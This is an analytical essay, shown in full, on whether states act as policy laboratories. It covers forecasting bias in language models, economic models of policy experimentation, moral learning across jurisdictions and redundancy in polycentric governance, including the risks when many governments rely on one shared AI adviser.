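For the first two, he asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chance that something will happen. The outcomes were all already settled. Each model overestimated the chance of a "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical of human forecasters.

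The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose 30% of events happen, and two people independently write down random numbers that average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Both will be far too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.9 even though they share no bias. The comparison with people is informative only if the human figure comes from the same calculation on similar questions. The tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes" is better evidence of a shared bias, because all three models erred in that direction on average.

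For the third condition, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and checked whether the Metaculus community's forecasts had moved towards his models' forecasts. They had, slightly, but they had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts do when news comes in. After allowing for this, he estimated that the community had moved an extra 2.3% of the distance towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. That is consistent with either no influence or a modest one. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

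People were also likely to pass this test. The later forecasts date from soon after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. Metaculus forecasters are also experienced, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models', so they had little reason to defer to a model. A legislator's aide who has one afternoon to learn about water rights has much more reason to defer.

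Spiro also concludes that the models learned existing human biases from the text they trained on. In questions from before ChatGPT, people and models were most biased on largely the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points. The resemblance disappeared in later questions, but there were only sixty of those and the change could easily be due to chance. Five topics are too few to establish Spiro's conclusion, but it is plausible. If it is right, a shared adviser would seldom introduce a mistake that nobody had made before. Officials who already held the common mistaken view would become more sure of it, and those who had doubted it might stop doubting it.

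## Do states that try different policies discover which ones fail?

When most officials share a mistaken view, a few states can still reveal the mistake if they act on a different view and get better results. Justice Brandeis made the best-known version of this argument for federalism in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932).

### The ice trade in Oklahoma

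Under the 1925 Oklahoma law, a state commission could refuse someone a licence if existing ice firms met local needs. The New State Ice Company had a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City when a man named Liebmann bought land there and started building a rival plant without applying for a licence. The company sued to stop him and lost in three courts. In the third, six justices held that selling ice was an ordinary private business, much like selling groceries, and that Oklahoma could not keep people out of it just because it already had enough sellers.

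The country was in the Great Depression, which many people blamed partly on unbridled competition. Some wanted a licence like Oklahoma's for every industry that could already produce more than it sold. Brandeis did not claim that Oklahoma's law was wise, and he wrote that "nobody knows" whether these people were right. But scientists and inventors had made progress by trial and error, and he thought a state should be free to do the same. The majority replied that a state cannot take away a constitutional liberty by calling its law an experiment.

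By then the law was about seven years old, and an official of the ice trade's association testified that firms had improved their ice and service since 1925. The company's lawyers credited the law, while Liebmann's said firms could have made the same improvements without it. Firms may also have had to improve to keep their customers, since the majority mentioned that households could now buy an appliance that made ice in the kitchen. Nobody could separate these causes by looking at Oklahoma alone. Arkansas passed a similar law in 1929 anyway, and legislators in five other states introduced bills.

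### What a policy laboratory needs

For states to find out from one another which policies fail, four things have to be in place:

- Varied policies. States have to do different things, or there is nothing to compare.
- Measured outcomes. Someone has to record prices, shortages and complaints, preferably from before the law began and in the same way everywhere.
- Credible attribution. There must be good grounds for thinking that the law caused the change, and not the kitchen refrigerator or a cool summer.
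- People willing to learn. The results are useless if officials elsewhere never hear of them, or hear of them and don't care.

It is often hard to tell whether a state's policy caused the results that followed. In *The Perils of Experimentation*, Livermore cites an objection by the legal scholars Edward Rubin and Malcolm Feeley, who compare state experiments to a study in which the subjects choose their own treatment. For example, if the states that license ice sellers are those where the trade was already in trouble, high prices there may have led to the law rather than resulted from it.

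A central government can sometimes test policies better than states do. *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (Wiseman and Owen, 2018) describes how the US Department of Agriculture responded when dust storms were stripping farms of their topsoil. The department built research stations in remote farming areas, used different methods in different regions and studied how to persuade farmers to adopt them. The programme that grew out of this work has produced hundreds of scientific papers about which conservation practices work. A country can therefore vary its policies and measure their results well without relying on the states to do either.

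### Waiting for someone else to go first

A new policy costs money to try and may fail, while copying one that has worked is cheap. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, concluded that local governments acting alone would probably not innovate much, partly because politicians avoid risks and partly because each government can wait for another to bear the cost, which economists call free-riding.

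Suppose two neighbouring states are considering a two-year job-training scheme. In either state, the scheme is equally likely to work, gaining the state $6 million a year, or to fail, costing it $10 million a year. A state that tries the scheme loses $2 million on average in the first year. It continues into the second year only if the scheme worked, which gains it $3 million on average, so the experiment is worth $1 million overall. But if the scheme always has the same result in both states, a state that lets its neighbour go first gets the $3 million without the $2 million loss, so each would rather wait for the other to try it.

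Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, uses a model of this kind to compare separate governments with a central one. Two regions choose, in each of two periods, between a familiar policy with a known payoff and a new one. The new policy's payoff in region i in period t is

θᵢ + εᵢₜ,

where θᵢ is its lasting effect in that region and εᵢₜ is luck, which changes from one period to the next. A trial gives a clue to the lasting effect without revealing it exactly. It also gives the other region a clue if the lasting effects in the two regions are correlated. (This is a correlation between a policy's results in two places, not between two people's errors.) The central government has to choose the same policy for both regions.

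The job-training example leaves out luck, but it is enough to illustrate Strumpf's main result.

| Average gain over two years | Same result in both states | Unrelated results |
|---|---|---|
| A state that tries the scheme | $1 million | $1 million |
| A state that waits while its neighbour tries | $3 million | nothing |
| Both states together, if a central government tries it in both | $2 million | −$1 million |

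Strumpf finds that, leaving aside policies that look extremely good or bad from the start, a central government experiments more than separate states would only when the correlation between the regions' payoffs is large and positive. If a policy always has the same results in two states, a central government will try it, while separate states will each hope that the other does. If the results are unrelated, a state learns nothing from its neighbour's trial and has to run its own. A central government would then be less willing to try the policy, because it could easily work in one state and fail in the other.

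States are more tempted to wait for others to experiment when there are fifty of them than when there are two, because any of the other forty-nine might go first. But if there are several new policies to try, separate states may experiment more than a central government would. A state learns more by trying something different from its neighbour than by repeating the same trial, so the wish to benefit from other states' experiments encourages variety.

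### What elections do to experiments

In Strumpf's model, the central government cannot treat regions differently. He defends this assumption partly by arguing that voters would resist being given the least promising experiment. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, think the assumption is unrealistic. Britain's experience supports their view. A 2003 survey identified well over a hundred pilot schemes there in the previous five years, including payments for staying in school in 15 areas and anti-smoking projects in 26.

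Cai and Treisman consider how elections affect politicians' willingness to experiment. A local candidate needs the votes of the people who would suffer if an experiment failed, and gets no votes from people elsewhere who would benefit if it succeeded. A national candidate can lose some districts and still win, so she can promise a risky experiment in one place to benefit voters elsewhere.

This could go wrong. Suppose there are three districts and the job-training scheme has a one-in-ten chance of working, with the same result everywhere. Testing it in one district costs that district $7.8 million on average and benefits each of the others by $0.6 million. The country loses $6.6 million overall, but voters in two of the three districts are better off. Strumpf's unwilling voters may be right to object, but they are in the minority. Cai and Treisman conclude that centralisation usually leads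 to too much experimentation and decentralisation to too little.

The model behind this conclusion treats each government as a single decision-maker. In a real national legislature, the unlucky district would have a representative who could bargain or obstruct, so the danger of too much experimentation is probably smaller than in the model. The danger of too little may be greater at both levels, because politicians who try nothing new cannot be blamed for a failed experiment. *Political accountability and policy experimentation* argues that when voters are unsure how competent their politicians are, the need for re-election can lead politicians to prefer the status quo.

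### Experiments that are no use to the neighbours

In Brandeis's account, a courageous state can experiment without putting other states at risk. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2013) point out that the experiment may not benefit other states either, because states want different things and a policy that succeeds in one may be of little use to another.

In one model, policies lie along a line. The line could be the share of a family's health insurance that the state pays, with one state preferring to pay 40% and its neighbour 60%. Each state designs and tests a scheme, then adopts either its own or the other's. If each scheme has a 50% chance of working, exactly one will work half the time, and the state whose scheme failed may want to borrow the other. Borrowing is easier when the designs are closer, so the states would do best as a pair by testing something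 like 45% and 55%.

Callander and Harstad find that the states move their policies apart, testing perhaps 35% and 65%. Each gives up a little of what it wants to make its policy less appealing to its neighbour, which then has a reason to run its own trial instead of waiting for the result. The more alike the states are, the further apart they push their policies, because similar states are the most tempted to free-ride. A governor seems unlikely to make her own policy worse for this reason. It is more plausible that she has no reason to make it useful to other states.

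Callander and Harstad suggest that partial centralisation can help. Suppose two states experiment first, knowing that a central government will later impose one policy on both. Each state then competes to have its own policy chosen, so it has more reason to experiment and to choose something its neighbour could accept. But the losing state may have to adopt a policy it likes less than its own. And if the central government picks a policy that only seemed to work, the mistake spreads from one state to the whole country.

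### Do states copy what works?

These models describe incentives and don't measure what real legislatures do. Some of the best evidence comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program, through which American states insure poor children. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied how states changed the program from 1998 to 2001. For each year, he compared every state with every other to see which imitated which. Ohio copying Texas and Texas copying Ohio count separately, so fifty states make 2,450 pairs.

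Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to imitate states with successful policies than states with failing ones. Success mattered more when a change cut costs than when it raised them, and more when a legislature made the change than when an administrative agency did. States also tended to copy others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbors.

This is better evidence of learning than a count of similar laws, because legislators can copy a law without knowing whether it works. Strumpf repeats a well-known story about a California trade law of 1931, which ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typing errors. But imitation is hard to prove even with Volden's method. Callander and Harstad mention that Volden and two colleagues later showed that copying is often difficult to distinguish from states learning separately. If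 Ohio and Texas both try an expensive scheme and find that it fails, they may replace it with the same cheaper one. One would then seem to have copied the other, even if neither had paid any attention to what the other did.

Children's insurance is also fairly easy to learn about, since officials can count the insured children and measure what it costs to cover them. In *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, Karch (2024) uses it as an example of states learning from results, but adds that lawmakers may also copy a policy because they think it will help them get re-elected.

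Livermore bases a wider criticism of state experiments on this. He distinguishes deliberative information, which concerns whether a policy does any good or whether its aim is worthwhile, from political information, which concerns who supports it and how it affects a politician's career. The same experiment usually produces both. When towns banned smoking in bars, some owners feared losing customers. Most studies found little or no harm to small businesses, and public health groups used these findings to promote bans elsewhere. Politicians could see that voters seldom punished those who had passed the bans. Tobacco companies could test whether complaints about harm to business or about smokers' rights worked better.

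Evidence from the early smoking bans badly hurt the tobacco industry, though Livermore suggests that in the mid-1990s someone might reasonably have expected the industry to gain most from states' experiments, because it was so much better organised. Other cases have gone worse. Differences between states have produced plenty of data on whether the death penalty deters murder, but people's moral views strongly influence how they read the data, and Livermore doubts that many people have learned much from it. A policy can also spread because it wins elections, even if it fails at its purpose. Politicians in very different places learned never to look soft on crime, and Livermore thinks the resulting policies were almost certainly bad for people's well-being.

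### Fifty laboratories with one adviser

States that share an AI adviser could still notice some failures. If the adviser predicts that a new scheme will insure 100,000 children and only 10,000 enrol, officials can see that something has gone wrong, because the enrolment figures do not depend on the adviser's reasoning. This is true even if all fifty states have adopted the scheme, though it would then be harder to tell what would have happened without it.

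The variety of policies that states try is more at risk from a common adviser. Cai and Treisman found that even without one, separate governments may all choose the same experiment because it looks the most promising. This becomes more likely if every state gets its ranking from the same source. Suppose there are five possible schemes, and each has an independent 30% chance of being one that works everywhere. If all fifty states test the top-ranked scheme, they will learn a great deal about it but nothing about the other four, and they will have a 30% chance of finding one that works. If ten states test each scheme, the chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

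Officials could avoid this problem by asking an adviser to propose a different scheme for each state. The central government in Cai and Treisman's model similarly picks a variety of experiments to improve its chance of a useful discovery. But someone would have to organise this, because fifty officials who each ask for the best scheme will probably get similar answers. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, even models promised a reward for differing gave more similar answers than people did.

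An AI adviser that reports every state's results to every other state would help good policies spread, but it would also weaken the incentive to go first. A legislature that once had to send staff to study a neighbour's programme could wait for the neighbour to try a policy, then get a summary of the results in a minute.

States may also converge on what they measure, which is harder to notice than fifty identical laws. Livermore gives the example of cities that banned single-use plastic bags to reduce waste. Shops may switch to thicker, supposedly reusable bags that customers throw away just as often. A city that counts thin bags will then report a success, even though weighing its plastic waste might show that the ban has achieved nothing. If every city takes the adviser's suggestion to count thin bags, they will all have accurate figures and draw the same wrong conclusion. If cities chose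 their own measures, most might still make this mistake, but one that weighed its waste would be enough to make the others look again.

The same risk arises when officials ask the adviser what caused a result. An adviser that overlooked kitchen refrigerators would tell every state that asked that its licensing law had improved the ice. A good adviser might point out the refrigerators to a part-time legislature with no research staff. It could also suggest a fairer test, such as choosing by lot which towns start licensing first.

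An AI adviser could probably help most by telling states what others have learned. The states in Volden's study paid particular attention to states like themselves, so a rural conservative legislature might never hear of a cheap and successful programme in a liberal city. An adviser could tell the legislators about it, but could not make them want to use it. Legislators can also ask the same adviser which policies win votes, and a policy that wins votes could then spread to all fifty states as quickly as a better way to insure children.

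## Can comparing jurisdictions reveal moral mistakes?

Enrolment figures can show that a children's insurance scheme has failed, but no figure shows directly that a punishment is unjust. Still, people who defend a law on moral grounds usually also make predictions about it, and those predictions can turn out to be false.

### Experiments in living

In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested that people could learn about values by trying them out. He called for "different experiments of living" so that the worth of each way of life could be "proved practically". He meant experiments that injure nobody else, in matters that mainly concern the people who try them. Giving up meat yourself stays within those limits, but a state ban on meat does not, because many residents never volunteered. Muldoon (2015),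 in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, nevertheless extends the idea to politics, arguing that a society can justify its political culture by its ability to reject consensus views and try alternatives.

In a 1991 article on Mill, Elizabeth Anderson considered what would count as the result of an experiment in living. Her main example, as Schliesser (2024) recounts in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, is Mill's own life. Mill's father raised him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasure was the only good. At twenty Mill fell into a deep depression, which Bentham's theory could neither explain nor cure. Anderson treats this as evidence against the theory, because a conception of the good should make sense to the person who lives by it and help her understand and get through a crisis.

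On Anderson's reading, experience can count against a rule in two ways. Suppose a state imposes a night curfew on teenagers because it expects crime to fall. If crime stays the same, the justification rested on a false belief. If crime does fall, families may still find that they cannot endorse a life in which the police stop their children on the way home from work.

The American philosopher John Dewey had a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought we test value judgments by acting on them and seeing whether the results are satisfactory. The difficulty is that a slaveholder might have been quite satisfied with slavery.

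### Votes for women

In December 1869 the Territory of Wyoming gave women the vote. Its legislators had mixed motives. Men outnumbered women there by about six to one, and some legislators hoped the publicity would attract settlers. In 1871 the legislature tried to repeal the law, but the governor vetoed the repeal and the override failed by one vote.

Opponents of women's suffrage predicted that politics would set wives against husbands and that few women would vote. In Wyoming women did vote, and family life carried on. Brewers feared that women would ban alcohol, but Wyoming did not vote for statewide prohibition until 1918. Some supporters' predictions were no better. In 1893 the lower house of Wyoming's legislature, whose members needed women's votes, declared that women's suffrage had done no harm and had helped to banish crime and poverty. The first claim is easier to believe than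 the second, since nobody had separated the effect of women's votes from everything else that had changed in a frontier territory.

Some of the disagreement was about principles rather than predictions. Many opponents thought that a family should speak in politics through its male head, and nothing that happened in Wyoming could refute that view. Many suffragists thought that people who must obey the law should have a say in making it. Their argument would have been just as strong if Wyoming's women had voted foolishly, and men did not have to show that they voted wisely.

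Utah is a better case for Anderson's second kind of result. Women there gained the vote in 1870. Congress took it away in 1887 as part of a campaign against polygamy, and the women fought for it and won it back when Utah became a state in 1896. They had lived both with and without the vote, which makes their preference for having it good evidence. But some reformers had expected Utah's women to vote against polygamy, and many of the women publicly defended it instead. Their defence might have been evidence in polygamy's favour, or it might only have reflected what their church had taught them.

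By 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment barred every state from denying anyone the vote because of sex, fifteen of the forty-eight states had already given women full voting rights. Their experience had made the practical objections hard to defend, but it had not settled whether women had a moral right to vote.

### Same-sex marriage

Massachusetts became the first American state to marry same-sex couples in May 2004. Opponents warned that marriage would lose its meaning and that fewer men and women would marry or stay together. The state's divorce rate was already low and remained among the lowest in the country. This proves little by itself, but the predicted decline did not appear in the states that followed either.

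Opponents of same-sex marriage were right about some things, including that there would be disputes with traders who had religious objections. In 2012 a Colorado baker refused to make a wedding cake for two men who were going to marry in Massachusetts. The US Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2018, on narrow grounds.

Divorce rates are also irrelevant to someone who believes that marriage is by its nature the union of a man and a woman, but differences between states challenge that belief in another way. In 2013 James Obergefell and John Arthur, who lived in Ohio, flew to Maryland to marry because Ohio would not allow it. Arthur was dying, and Ohio refused to name Obergefell as his surviving spouse on the death certificate. They were married in Maryland but legally strangers in Ohio, so anyone defending Ohio's rule had to explain what good it did in their case. Obergefell's lawsuit led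 to the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that every state must allow same-sex couples to marry.

By then, voters or legislators had introduced same-sex marriage in only eleven states. Courts had required it in most of the others that allowed it, so its spread is poor evidence that states were learning from one another. Public opinion also changed in states that still banned it. People there may have learned from Massachusetts, or from gay friends and relatives in their own states.

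### Counting state laws as moral evidence

The Supreme Court sometimes treats the number of states with a law as evidence of the country's moral standards. *New Majoritarian Constitutionalism* (Landau, 2018) describes this as part of a majoritarian view, in which judges derive the Constitution's meaning from signs of consensus among citizens. The best-known examples concern the Eighth Amendment, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments".

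*Evolving Standards Under Pressure* (Mascetti, 2026) traces the method to a 1958 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment must draw its meaning from "evolving standards of decency". Since 1976 the Court has applied this test in two steps. It first looks for a national consensus against the punishment, mainly in state legislation and in how often juries impose the sentence (*Addressing the Supreme Court's Half-Baked Eighth Amendment Majoritarianism*, 2023). The justices then judge for themselves whether the punishment is excessive, given the aims of retribution and deterrence.

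In 1989 the US Supreme Court refused to ban the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, when only two states with the death penalty prohibited it. By the time of *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), sixteen more had done so, and the Court reversed itself. The majority gave less weight to the total than to the fact that the states were moving consistently in one direction. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) the Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, reversing another 1989 decision. The trend was weaker in this case, since only five states had dropped the practice since 1989. But the total was thirty states in both cases, of which eighteen exempted the group and twelve had no death penalty.

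Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented in both cases, objected to including the twelve states without the death penalty. The other eighteen were fewer than half of the thirty-eight states that had it, and he compared counting the twelve to asking the Amish which electric car they prefer. The comparison is a little unfair, because a state that executes nobody does reject executing 17-year-olds, even if it has never considered whether they are less to blame than adults.

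*Counting States* makes the deeper objection that a legislator who votes to end a punishment in her own state may still believe that other states should be free to keep it. If the Court counts her vote toward a national consensus against those states, it gives the vote a meaning she never intended. Jacobi (2006), in *The Subtle Unraveling of Federalism*, also rejects as illogical the use of state legislation as evidence of an evolving national consensus. The method is odd for federalism because it lets states differ only until enough of them agree. The Court then removes the remaining differences, along with any chance of learning from them.

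Blackman (2014), in *Laboratories of Liberty, Substantive Federalism, the 8th Amendment, and Dignity*, sees a further imbalance in the opinions of Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote for the majority in *Roper*. On this reading, Kennedy treats state laws that grant a liberty as evidence of what the Constitution requires, but treats state laws that take one away, such as bans on same-sex marriage, as violations of it. This makes sense if the justices already know which changes are moral progress, but then counting state laws adds little to their own judgment.

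Recent laws have tested that assumption. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) the Court banned the death penalty for the rape of a child, which six states allowed. Mascetti discusses new laws in Florida, Tennessee, Idaho, Arkansas and Oklahoma that authorise it anyway, and thinks the Court should reconsider its decision on narrow grounds. Under the Court's own method, these laws are evidence that standards have changed in the other direction. *Abolition in Waiting* (2023) warns that recent decisions threaten to replace that method with a more limited one based on the Amendment's original meaning.

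Even a perfect count measures only what legislators think is right, and they can all be wrong. In 1900, forty-one of the forty-five states denied women full voting rights. The count is also weaker evidence if the legislatures did not judge independently. In *Atkins*, the Court was impressed that sixteen legislatures had moved consistently in the same direction, but they may have followed one another or the same campaign.

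### When local authority shelters injustice

The worst moral errors in American history are an argument against leaving such questions to the states. A chapter published by the Hoover Institution describes states' rights as "inextricably entangled" with slavery until the Civil War. Free and slave states lay side by side for decades, and slavery persisted even though anyone could compare them. The separation between states protected the slave states from correction by outsiders, and inside those states enslaved people, who knew the most about slavery, could not vote or testify against a white person in court. After the war, states and towns built a system of racial segregation, and better laws in Massachusetts did little for a Black child in Mississippi in 1950. Segregation lasted until the federal courts and Congress dismantled it in the 1950s and 1960s.

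Central authority was not reliably better, though. In 1850 Congress required officials in free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and several northern states passed laws to obstruct this. In 1896 the Supreme Court upheld segregation for the whole country. If the national government had decided every question about race in 1850, it might well have spread slavery further. The strongest conclusion from this history is that a state should not have the last word on the basic rights of people who have no say in its decisions.

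In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, Grumbach (2022) makes a recent version of the case against the states, which he also develops in his book *Laboratories against Democracy*. He scored each state's democracy from 2000 to 2018 on 51 measures, such as waiting times at polling stations and how far electoral districts favour one party. He then compared changes in states where Republicans took control with changes elsewhere. Republican control lowered a state's score by about half a standard deviation, much of it through the drawing of districts and changes to voting rules after the 2010 elections. Close party competition and changes in a state's racial make-up explained much less.

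Grumbach concludes that national parties drive these changes, which weakens the idea of fifty separate experiments. Jacobin's *American Federalism Isn’t a Boon for Democracy — It’s a Disease*, a sympathetic review of his book, cites the 26 states, all with Republican leaders, that withdrew early from the federal programmes of extra unemployment benefits in 2021. Their decisions were closer to one shared judgment than to 26 separate ones.

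Grumbach's score itself rests on moral judgments, since someone who thinks that convicted criminals should lose the vote will not agree that this makes a state less democratic. Grumbach also acknowledges that a majority may support an undemocratic policy, a difficulty philosophers call Wollheim's paradox. Surveys have found majority support for some restrictions on voting. And he could measure the decline only because other states had not followed the same path. He quotes another political scientist, Philip Rocco, who thinks that uneven democracy is better than having every state equally undemocratic, but who adds that the worst states damage democracy as a whole. Federalism does little to contain this damage, because states draw the districts for Congress and run national elections.

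### When the adviser also interprets the results

Suppose all fifty states adopt the teenage curfew on the recommendation of a shared adviser, and a year later ask it whether the curfew has worked. Police figures can still reveal a false prediction about crime, but a moral mistake is harder to detect. If the adviser recommended the curfew because it gave too little weight to teenagers' freedom, it will probably give too little weight to their complaints as well. It might reduce 4,000 angry letters to a line about "some inconvenience", and every state would receive an evaluation with the same error as the recommendation.

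A shared adviser could also discourage a state from being the first to differ. When Wyoming's legislators gave women the vote in 1869, they acted partly for local reasons that had little to do with justice. An adviser trained on the respectable opinion of the time would probably have recommended against it. Today's models learn from a much wider range of views, but a similar worry applies to moral questions that most people still get wrong. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warns that a model trained on the language of one period can preserve that period's values and may even impede movements that use language to shift power. Developers can reduce this risk by updating their models, but new training text takes time to reflect a change in moral opinion.

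The people who live under a rule know things about it that the adviser does not. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines what happened after slavery ended in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Many white abolitionists had firm ideas about what free labour should look like. The freed people contested those terms, and Anderson argues that they won more freedom than the abolitionists' moral arguments alone would have given them. She concludes that people are more likely to correct a systematic moral bias when everyone affected by a social experiment can help to design and interpret it. This is one philosopher's reading of three complicated histories, but it helps to explain why comparing free and slave states had achieved so little while enslaved people had no say.

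Testimony can reflect the adviser's errors too. In the early nineteenth century Robert Owen ran the Scottish factory village of New Lanark as a social experiment, and claimed it had proved his principles universal. Schliesser points out that the villagers learned those principles from a very early age, so their approval would have been weak evidence that the principles were right. Teenagers who ask the same adviser why they have a curfew may likewise come to accept its reasons.

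People may also lack the words for what is wrong. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could only give "personal reasons" for leaving, and the state turned her down. In 1975 she and other women began to call such treatment sexual harassment. A program that sorted claims into the categories of the time would also have filed hers under personal reasons, whereas an official who listened to her account might have realised that the form was missing a category.

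## What is gained when several authorities work on the same problem?

An American with Carmita Wood's complaint can now take it to a state agency or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and later to a court. If one has no category for what happened, another may. These bodies can all look at the same case, whereas Ohio and Texas decide similar questions about different people.

### Polycentric governance

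In *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "polycentric" for tasks in which many people adjust their actions to one another without a director. His main example was science, which he compared to a group assembling a large jigsaw puzzle. If each helper took a handful of pieces home, few pieces in any handful would fit together. A leader could not plan the work either, because nobody knows what the next piece will make possible. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other. Polanyi thought that judges develop the common law in a similar way, by responding to each other's decisions.

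Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) applied the idea to American cities, where dozens of municipalities, counties and special districts may serve one metropolitan area. Reformers called this organised chaos and wanted each area to have a single government, which the article nicknamed "Gargantua". The three replied that different services suit areas of different sizes. A playground serves a few streets, while smog control may have to cover a whole valley. They called a system polycentric if it has many formally independent centres of decision. McGinnis quotes their warning that whether the centres actually function independently is "an empirical question in particular cases".

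Polycentric governance is a broader idea than federalism. A federation usually has a national government and regions that do not overlap. In a polycentric system, the centres may overlap, differ greatly in size and compete with each other. For example, one house can stand in a city, a county, a school district and a water district, each with different boundaries. Allen (2013) also distinguishes polycentric government from decentralised government. A centre that has handed out some of its authority can presumably take it back, but a polycentric system has no such centre. Vincent Ostrom thought that a true federation had no such centre either. According to Wagner (2005), he saw federalism as a compound republic, not as a form of administrative decentralisation.

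### Police departments and irrigation canals

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and Vincent's wife, tested these ideas for decades and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Her prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), reviews this work. In the early 1970s, she and her colleagues compared small independent police departments near Indianapolis with the large city force. They chose similar neighbourhoods on either side of the city's boundary and asked residents about crime and how the police had responded. The small departments did better. Similar studies in Chicago, St. Louis and other cities found no large department that outperformed small ones in similar neighbourhoods across several measures.

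The researchers could not assign neighbourhoods to police forces at random, and a suburb that keeps its own police may have unusually active residents. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that bigger departments were better. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987) also challenged the usual advice to merge local governments.

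A later study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. The overlap was therefore less wasteful than reformers had feared, but it gave residents less backup than a map of the departments might suggest. The most efficient areas had many departments running patrols but only a few providing radio communications and crime laboratories. This is good evidence for sharing expert services, though a laboratory that contaminates its samples can mislead every department that uses it.

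Ostrom is best known for her work on common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests, where it is hard to keep people out and what one person takes is gone for everyone else. In Nepal, she and her colleagues compared more than 200 irrigation systems, some built and run by government engineers and others run by farmers. The farmers' systems tended to produce more food, get more water to fields at the far end of the canal and stay in better repair. Farmers who had made the rules themselves could also see who was breaking them. Studies of forests around the world likewise challenged the assumption that governments always protect a resource better than its users do.

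### The case for redundancy

Ostrom's police departments mostly did different jobs. The political scientist Martin Landau defended having several bodies do the same job. His 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought that government agencies could be reliable for the same reason. He adds that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

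Suppose n authorities each inspect a dam, and each has a probability p of missing a crack. If their failures are independent, the chance that they all miss it is pⁿ. So three authorities that each miss one crack in ten would all miss only one in a thousand.

A common cause of failure changes this result a great deal. Suppose that in 1% of cases a flaw in the standard testing equipment hides the crack from everyone. If c is the probability of this common cause, and q is each inspector's chance of failing when it is absent, the chance that they all fail is

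c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

To keep each inspector's overall failure rate at 10%, q has to be about 9.1%.

| Number of inspectors | All miss the crack, independent failures | All miss the crack, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

With three inspectors, a flaw that appears in one case out of a hundred makes total failure about eleven times as likely. Hiring more inspectors cannot bring the chance of total failure below 1%, so it would be better to spend the money on a second kind of equipment.

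The formula also assumes that one success is enough, which is true of finding a crack. But if any of three bodies can veto a new medicine, and each independently rejects 10% of good ones, patients will lose 27% of good medicines (1 − 0.9³). Agencies, unlike mechanical backups, can also leave the work to each other. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) models agencies that choose how hard to work. He finds that several can be less effective than one, but that redundancy can help a politician whose agencies do not share her aims.

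Rivalry can also make agencies work harder. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) examines transport planning in three American metropolitan areas. In Minneapolis and St Paul in the early 1970s, one agency wanted a rail system and another preferred buses, so each had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's plan. Bendor also points out that a second agency can be worth having even if its failures are not fully independent of the first's. In the table, a second inspector still cuts the chance of missing the crack from 10% to 1.8%.

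### Parallel courts of appeals

The United States has thirteen federal courts of appeals, twelve of which serve regions called circuits. An appeals court's reading of a federal statute binds the trial courts in its own circuit but not those elsewhere. The same statute can therefore mean one thing in Ohio and another in California, a disagreement lawyers call a circuit split. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* counts nearly 100 splits that emerged or widened in 2025 and were still unresolved when it was written.

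The Supreme Court can settle a split among lower courts, but it chooses its cases and often waits for several courts to consider a question first, which lawyers call percolation. Estreicher and Sexton, in *Redefining the Supreme Court's Role*, argue that there is too much litigation for the Court to be the final check on every error. They want it to manage the other courts' lawmaking and intervene only when necessary. Percolation, they say, also gives the justices a range of wordings for a legal rule and, in areas such as trial procedure, lets them see how competing rules work in practice.

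Coenen and Davis (2021), in *Percolation’s Value*, doubt that this usually justifies the wait. They consider five kinds of information that percolation might provide:

- New arguments. The justices would probably hear these anyway, because 98% of Supreme Court cases attract briefs from outsiders, known as amicus briefs. Lower-court judges have special insight mainly into how courts run.
- A variety of facts. A court that sees one case may wrongly assume that later ones will resemble it. Earlier cases can correct this impression, but only if the justices study them, and a narrow ruling would reduce the danger.
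- Evidence of results. In a 2012 case about eyewitness evidence, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that four circuits had adopted the rule she favoured without a flood of claims. Her only support was a citation to the four decisions that had adopted it.
- Public reactions. Few people notice lower-court rulings on obscure questions, and opinion polls already cover the famous ones.
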